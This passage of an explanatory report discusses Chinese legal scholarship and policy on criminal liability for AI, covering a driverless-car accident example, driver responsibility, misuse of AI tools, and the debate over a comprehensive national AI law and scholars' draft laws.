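Scholars disagree about how much protection permitted risk gives a maker. Chu Chencheng, in *自动汽车程序设计中解决“电车难题”的刑法正当性*, considers software that must choose between the lives of passengers and pedestrians. Chu would exempt its designers if self-driving cars bring a general benefit and the designers have met a statutory duty to do their best. Pi Yong (2022) disagrees in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, an article on the criminal liability of makers of self-driving cars. Pi thinks permitted risk offers no lawful and reasonable solution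 for such emergencies, and that following an algorithm safety standard makes only the production of the car lawful. Zhou's standard of reasonable safeguards may also require more than compliance with official rules, but this is unclear from the abstract.

### A driverless-car accident

The abstract does not apply the theory to a particular accident, so the following example is not Zhou's own. It adapts a model case on civil liability from judges of the Beijing Financial Court, which CCTV (2026) reported in *智能驾驶发生交通事故谁来赔？*. A carmaker remotely installs new software on a car that can drive itself in some conditions but needs a person ready to take over. A few days later, with the software in control, the car hits a pedestrian. The car's log shows that it signalled the driver to take over, but the driver says there was no time to react. The pedestrian is seriously injured in the judges' version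 but dies in this one.

The first question is whether the death was avoidable. Investigators could run the car's recorded sensor data through the old software and other versions that the maker could have released. If any of these versions would have braked in time, the death was avoidable. If the pedestrian stepped out so close that no available system could have stopped the car, the maker was not negligent, even if its testing had been poor. The results might also be inconclusive, with the old software stopping the car in some runs but not in others. On the reasoning of Zhou's 2005 article, the maker should then be acquitted if the update had not clearly increased the danger.

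The accident would probably count as foreseeable if the maker's engineers knew, or would have learned from reasonable checks, that the new software was worse at recognising people in the dark. The maker need not have foreseen this particular pedestrian or street.

A court would next examine the maker's planning. It could consider whether the maker had collected reports of near misses, tested the update at night and kept a way to withdraw it quickly. The car's design also matters, for example whether it slows down when the software's confidence is low. A maker that had done these things reasonably well would not be negligent, even though someone died.

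Finally, the driver could rely on the software until it signalled for help, if it had shown no earlier sign of failing. The maker could rely on the driver to respond, unless the signal came too late for an ordinary person to do so. The Beijing judges draw a similar line in civil law. They would hold the maker responsible before the signal, and the driver once a reasonable time to react has passed. In their model case both were at fault, so they would divide the damages.

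Wei Chao (2024) reaches much the same conclusion in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*. Wei argues that a maker whose design defect causes an accident has breached its duty of care and created a risk the law does not permit. The user is not guilty because, under the principle of trust, the user could not foresee the car breaking traffic rules.

Wei and Zhou differ mainly over foresight. Wei holds that a maker that breaches its duty and creates such a risk can therefore foresee the harm, and cannot defend itself by saying that its algorithm is a "black box" whose workings nobody understands. Zhou treats foresight as a separate requirement. The difference would seldom matter for cars, because every maker knows that they can hit people, but it could matter for a new kind of harm that nobody had yet connected with the technology. Wei is also stricter about discrimination, and would in principle keep self-driving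 cars off the road until their makers have completely prevented their algorithms from treating people unequally.

Finding the right charge is harder. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, an article on accidents involving driver assistance, concludes that makers could be guilty of negligently causing death or serious injury, but not of the offence of causing a traffic accident, which applies to drivers. Pi thinks existing offences fit self-driving accidents badly and proposes a new system of liability centred on the maker. Under it, a maker that refused to carry out its safety duties would commit a crime if the circumstances were serious. This resembles the offence of refusing to carry out network-security duties, which prosecutors seldom use, so Pi's version would need clearer duties to work better. Zhou's theory of negligence could work without a new offence.

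Chinese law punishes a company only for offences that expressly apply to companies, and negligently causing death is not one of them. Prosecutors would therefore also have to decide which individuals to charge, perhaps from among hundreds of engineers and managers who each handled part of the software. Zhou's abstract refers only to those who design programs and make products.

### When is the driver still responsible?

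Most cars on Chinese roads have driver assistance but do not drive themselves, and the courts have made clear that the driver remains responsible for them. An Ranran (2026), in *读懂最高法新规*, recounts a case from September 2025 in which a drunk man fitted a device that defeated the car's driver monitoring, then slept in the passenger seat while it drove for 20 minutes. The court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to one and a half months' detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. The Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case in February 2026, establishing that an assistance system does not replace the driver. In September it added that people who use such devices and cause an accident are to be prosecuted if their conduct amounts to a crime.

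The case supports Zhou's point that people remain involved, but it was an easy one. Cases involving a safety operator, who is employed to watch a self-driving system and step in if it fails, are harder. Yang Ning (2025) studies fatal takeover failures in *人机共驾接管失败时安全员的过失责任* and accepts that the principle of trust can apply between a human and a machine. Whether the operator's reliance was reasonable would depend on the level of automation and on how the operator and system interact. This seems sensible, since an operator whose job is to catch the system's mistakes cannot rely on it as fully as a passenger can.

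A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the NPC's Standing Committee first considered in August 2026, would treat cars that only assist the driver as ordinary vehicles, as Liu Xi (2026) explains in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*. If a car is driving itself when it breaks a traffic rule, the maker or importer would be held responsible for the violation and would have to prove any claim that its system was not to blame. Wang Lina (2026) cautions in *自动驾驶出事，找谁赔？* that this does not automatically transfer criminal liability to carmakers. Under Zhou's theory it should not, because the car's traffic violation does not show that its maker failed to plan reasonably.

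### Deliberate misuse

When someone uses AI as a tool for an ordinary crime, that person is plainly responsible. The harder question is when the tool's developer should answer too. Liu Xianquan's scheme for weak AI covers the main combinations:

| Situation | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds a system solely for crime, and the user knows | Intentional crime | Intentional crime |
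| Developer builds a system solely for crime, but the user thinks it lawful | Intentional crime | Negligence if the user should have foreseen the harm |
| Developer builds a sound system for lawful use, and the user misuses it | No crime | Intentional crime or negligence, depending on the user's state of mind |
| Developer carelessly leaves a flaw, and the user knowingly exploits it | Negligence | Intentional crime |
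| Developer and user are both careless | Negligence | Negligence |
| Harm comes from technical limits that were hard to foresee | No crime | No crime |

Most cases that have reached the courts concern users. The legal scholar Chen Wei told Chen Lei that AI crime in China is concentrated in property offences and obscene material. In the Hubei voice-cloning case, the defendant visited the victims' homes, put them on the phone to accomplices, and earned only 1,700 yuan. The Hunan student who used fake videos to pass a facial check received a sentence of one year and ten months for theft.

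The Hunan verdict touches an old dispute about whether anyone can deceive a machine. Liu Xianquan distinguishes between exploiting a cash machine's malfunction, which is theft, and fooling its ability to recognise a customer, which is fraud. His example of theft is Xu Ting, who withdrew more than 170,000 yuan from a faulty machine in 2006 when his account held only about 170 yuan. On this view the student's fake videos look like fraud, because they fooled a recognition system. Liu attributes the opposing view, that a cash machine is simply a machine, to Zhang Mingkai. The theft conviction fits that view better, though the student was guilty of an existing crime on either view.

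Zhong Ruiyou (2026), the chief prosecutor of Jinhua in Zhejiang province, takes the same practical view of such cases in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行*. Zhong thinks prosecutors can apply traditional offences directly when AI is only a tool, even though it makes crime cheaper and easier to commit on a large scale. In a 2025 Beijing case, the court convicted four people of criminal copyright infringement for using simple prompts to generate infringing images. They had no artistic training and made more than 270,000 yuan in four months. Zhong sees gaps in the criminal code for other cases, because it has no offences aimed specifically at AI and its rules on causation and fault are unclear when several parties share control of a system.

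Deepfakes, or realistic fake images, video or sound, can do harm without any theft or fraud. In *人工智能时代深度伪造行为的刑法规制*, an article on how criminal law should deal with deepfakes, Liu Xianquan (2026) stresses how convincing and easy to make they are. Zhou's 2021 article on data processing mentions them only as one of the illegal ways contractors obtain data. Zhou's conditions for new crimes would allow a deepfake offence only where a fake causes serious harm that no existing crime covers, though this is an inference from Zhou's wider work.

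Zhou's theory of negligence would rarely apply to the developer of a voice-cloning tool that fraudsters use. Chinese law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly says so, and fraud requires intent. A developer that carelessly omitted safeguards would therefore not be guilty of fraud, though one that knowingly served criminals could be charged with assisting information-network crime.

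## Does Zhou want China to pass a comprehensive AI law?

Zhou probably does not want one soon, judging by Zhou's one known speech on the subject. In spring 2025, Zhou told a forum in Beijing that China's legislature recognised the need to regulate AI but saw no urgency for a comprehensive law. Zhou was also reluctant to adopt the European Union's risk-based approach. No later remark by Zhou on an AI law is known. The Chinese government has since become keener on one, but China still had no national AI law in early November 2026.

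### The 2025 speech

The source for the speech is *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach*, published by the regulatory news service MLex on April 1, 2025. MLex attributes the lack of urgency to the legislature, whose view Zhou was describing, and the reluctance about the EU to Zhou himself. The report is therefore better evidence of official thinking at the time than of Zhou's own wishes.

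Zhou may well have agreed with the legislature. MLex's headline mentions a need for research, and Zhou also demands research before lawmakers create a crime. But it is an inference that he would apply the same condition to AI regulation in general.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by the danger they pose. It bans a few, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and leaves most others largely unregulated. MLex's summary does not include Zhou's reasons for being reluctant to follow the Act. A common objection is that strict risk grading makes it harder for small companies to innovate. Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences notes this objection in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), which proposes trust as the purpose of AI law.

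Zhou's reluctance was not unusual. Chinese regulators did not want to copy the EU's approach in full, according to an earlier MLex analysis, *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024). Some scholars are more willing to learn from it. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) draw on the EU's AI Act to propose a Chinese law with general rules followed by specific ones. They too would adapt the model, by adjusting controls to where people use a system and by setting a clear minimum level of safety so that security concerns do not spread to everything.

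Rejecting the EU's method does not mean rejecting a comprehensive law, since China could pass a general law built on some other principle.

### One general law or many narrow rules

A comprehensive law would set common duties for AI developers and users across the economy. So far China has instead applied existing law and added narrow rules as problems appeared, including rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

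A recent example is the labelling rule, which China introduced without a general AI law and which has been in force since September 2025. AI-generated content must carry a visible label, and its file must contain a hidden one. Zhong Yiming (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, reports that a university team used hidden labels to trace a fake news story across borders in 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72 hours for such work. This is only one case, and many AI videos still carry no label.

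Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended this route when Chen Lei interviewed him for Legal Daily in July 2026. Zhi argued that a law covering all industries might contain little but vague principles, because they use AI so differently. Narrow rules can be more precise, while court cases and local experiments give lawmakers experience for a national law later. Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work. These conditions are sensible, but it isn't obvious when they would be met, because the technology will keep changing.

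The gradual route also has a weakness, because many of the narrow rules have low legal rank. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property when training models. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Zhong that courts can use the measures to explain what care a developer should take, but cannot rely on them directly to decide whether training infringes copyright. Settling that question would require a change to the Copyright Law or guidance from the top court. Even Zhi wants to move some current rules, such as those on registering algorithms, into higher-ranking law.

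Wang Yi makes a broader case for a single AI law, arguing that scattered rules leave some risks uncovered and regulate others twice. In 2024, industry leaders argued that existing laws were enough, according to MLex. By October 2026, companies were complaining of duplicated compliance work and too many procedures to complete in advance, as reported in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). A general law could reduce this burden only if it replaced some existing rules.

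Zhou wants nearly all crimes in one code, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Zhou favours a general AI law. The 1997 code came only after years of piecemeal rules, and AI law could develop in the same way. Zhou's preference for a single code does imply that an AI law should contain few crimes of its own, or none. Zhou has not publicly drawn either conclusion.

### Wang Hongyu and the official case for waiting

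Wang Hongyu has given the fullest official explanation of the gradual approach. In 2024 Wang was director of the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which does much of the preparatory work on laws for the NPC's Standing Committee. Wang called for a "tolerant, cautious and gradual" approach in a speech to an internet law conference in Beijing that July.

Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarised the speech. Wang wanted to start by interpreting existing law, for example to settle when developers may train models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council, China's cabinet, could make rules for particular applications such as connected cars. Amendments or short, quickly drafted laws, which Chinese officials call "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵), would address the urgent problems that remained. A general AI law would deal with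 basic questions across the field.

Wang's reasons were largely economic and strategic. He thought that excessive concern for safety could leave China behind in its competition with other major powers, and said that "not developing" was the greatest insecurity. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 as a warning. It required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle, and people often blame it for holding back the British car industry. The example shows that early rules can be foolish, but it is little help in deciding whether they should be general or narrow, since the Act was itself a narrow law about one technology.

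Wang also said that lawmakers should consider adjusting the criminal law to prevent serious abuses of AI. Zhou sets stricter conditions for creating new crimes. The two positions are compatible, but Wang's summary is too general to show whether he would accept all of Zhou's conditions.

Geopolitechs treated Wang's speech as the institution's view, because the commission has to approve such appearances. Zhou's speech is harder to classify because MLex gave both his legislative and university posts, and he could have been speaking in either role. His account of the legislature's view on the urgency of a law closely matched what Wang had said nine months earlier.

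Wang wrote about the subject again in a 2026 article for the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes the article as setting new priorities while keeping to the earlier thinking. The article is therefore evidence that the legislature's staff still favored a gradual approach, even as other parts of the government began to press for a comprehensive law.

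### What the scholars' drafts would do

Several groups of scholars have tried to speed up legislation by drafting an AI law themselves. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium on whether such a law was necessary and feasible, reports that by 2024 most scholars in the field favoured faster legislation. These scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and detailed rules.

One group published a Model AI Law in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024. It released the third version on March 29, 2025, three days before MLex reported Zhou's speech. Yang Xingfang (2025) writes in *智能向善的新解法* that this version added ethical oversight throughout a system's life and regular reviews of policy. The Model AI Law would require special permission for AI activities on a "negative list" and registration for others.

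A rival draft appeared in March 2024, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Its opening article names technological innovation as a purpose of the law, and the draft would place extra duties on the developers and providers of "critical AI". Both drafts grade AI in some way, so both are closer to the EU's method than Zhou's remark might suggest he would like.

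Scholars at Zhejiang University published a third draft AI law on September 24, 2026, after visiting more than 20 companies and cutting 174 articles to 99. In *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, Chen Qingyuan (2026) interviewed Sun Xiaoxia, who developed the draft's central theory. Sun argues that danger comes from a mismatch between a system's abilities, the reliability of its understanding and the task people give it. For example, a system that works well on routine medical scans may be unsafe for rare diseases. Sun would move such a system to easier work rather than ban it.

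The draft therefore grades a system's power to act and its reliability on four levels each, and the impact of its task on three. It presumes that tasks in areas such as health, employment, education or policing have a high impact. These areas resemble the EU's list of high-risk uses, but the Zhejiang draft also considers whether the system is good enough for the task. Sun admits that the team still has to work out how to test reliability and how large a mismatch must be before it matters. Without those answers, companies could not easily tell whether they were complying.

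The team's second version, published on November 7, allows a more concrete comparison with the gradual approach. It adds rules for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang Feng (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, describes a provision on actions with serious or barely reversible consequences, such as transferring money, publishing information, deleting important data or controlling equipment. Before an agent takes such an action, a person would have to confirm it, or the user would have to have set limits in advance on things such as the recipient, amount and period. If another law requires confirmation every time, advance limits would not be enough.

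If an agent paid a bill twice, investigators under the draft would ask whether the agent sent two instructions or the payment system carried out one instruction twice, and whether each company had taken the required precautions. Each company's liability would depend on its fault, its control over the process and its contribution to the loss. The user could complain to the company that provided the agent, and that company could not refuse the complaint by blaming a supplier. Whoever held the relevant records would normally have to answer a justified request for them within 15 working days.

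Under Wang's approach, a court would first apply existing law on contracts, agency and negligence. If such disputes became common, the financial regulator might require confirmation of large payments, and other regulators could later write their own rules on deleting data or controlling equipment. Each rule could suit its field, but users would have less protection until it took effect, and an agent working across several fields might fall under conflicting rules.

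Agents are therefore a good reason to have at least some general provisions. The draft also leaves much to existing law, such as the Civil Code, which would still determine whether an unauthorised order binds the user. But the team needed a second version only six weeks after the first, and Zhou and Wang could reasonably cite that as a reason not to put detailed rules in a statute that the NPC could only amend slowly.

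### The government moves faster than the legislature

The State Council's 2023 and 2024 plans listed a draft AI law as a bill to prepare for the Standing Committee. Progress then slowed, and the legal directory Chambers describes later work as a turn away from a comprehensive, standalone law. *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, a post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, reports, however, that some NPC deputies formally proposed a comprehensive law and that the Standing Committee's 2025 plan included it as a preliminary item.

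The legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. A new article commits the state to support AI research, computing infrastructure and training data, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. Zhi told Chen Lei that the new AI provisions give a solid legal basis for making AI trustworthy and controllable. The article is more a basis for further rules than a set of duties, because it does not specify what tests a developer must run or who pays when a system fails.

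Officials became more active in 2026, but the legislature used more cautious language than the government. In March, Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, promised to step up research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). Justice minister He Rong also promised faster research that month, according to Xinhua's *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Neither promised a bill by a particular date.

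On May 11 the State Council and the Standing Committee published their annual plans, both quoted by Chen Lei. The State Council wanted to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to start research and drafting promptly, but would schedule a review only as circumstances allowed. On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, Caixin reported. Wang also promised more rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, so the government now intends to pursue a comprehensive law and more specific rules together.

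China is still adding narrower rules on AI. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would require self-driving cars to pass a test of whether they follow traffic rules before they go on the road, and would forbid makers from exaggerating what the cars can do, according to People's Daily. Cities are experimenting too, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the official magazine Outlook (瞭望), presents local AI laws as a way to prepare for national rules. Over the next five years, the Supreme People's Court plans to refine its rules on AI disputes, according to Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026).

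On November 4, 2026, the Standing Committee's leaders discussed bills on subjects including water and Antarctica, as well as an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's account of the meeting lists no AI law.

It is unclear whether Zhou's position has changed along with the government's. The abstract of his 2026 article on negligence does not mention a general AI law. If the State Council submits a bill during the current congress, Zhou's committee will have to review it.
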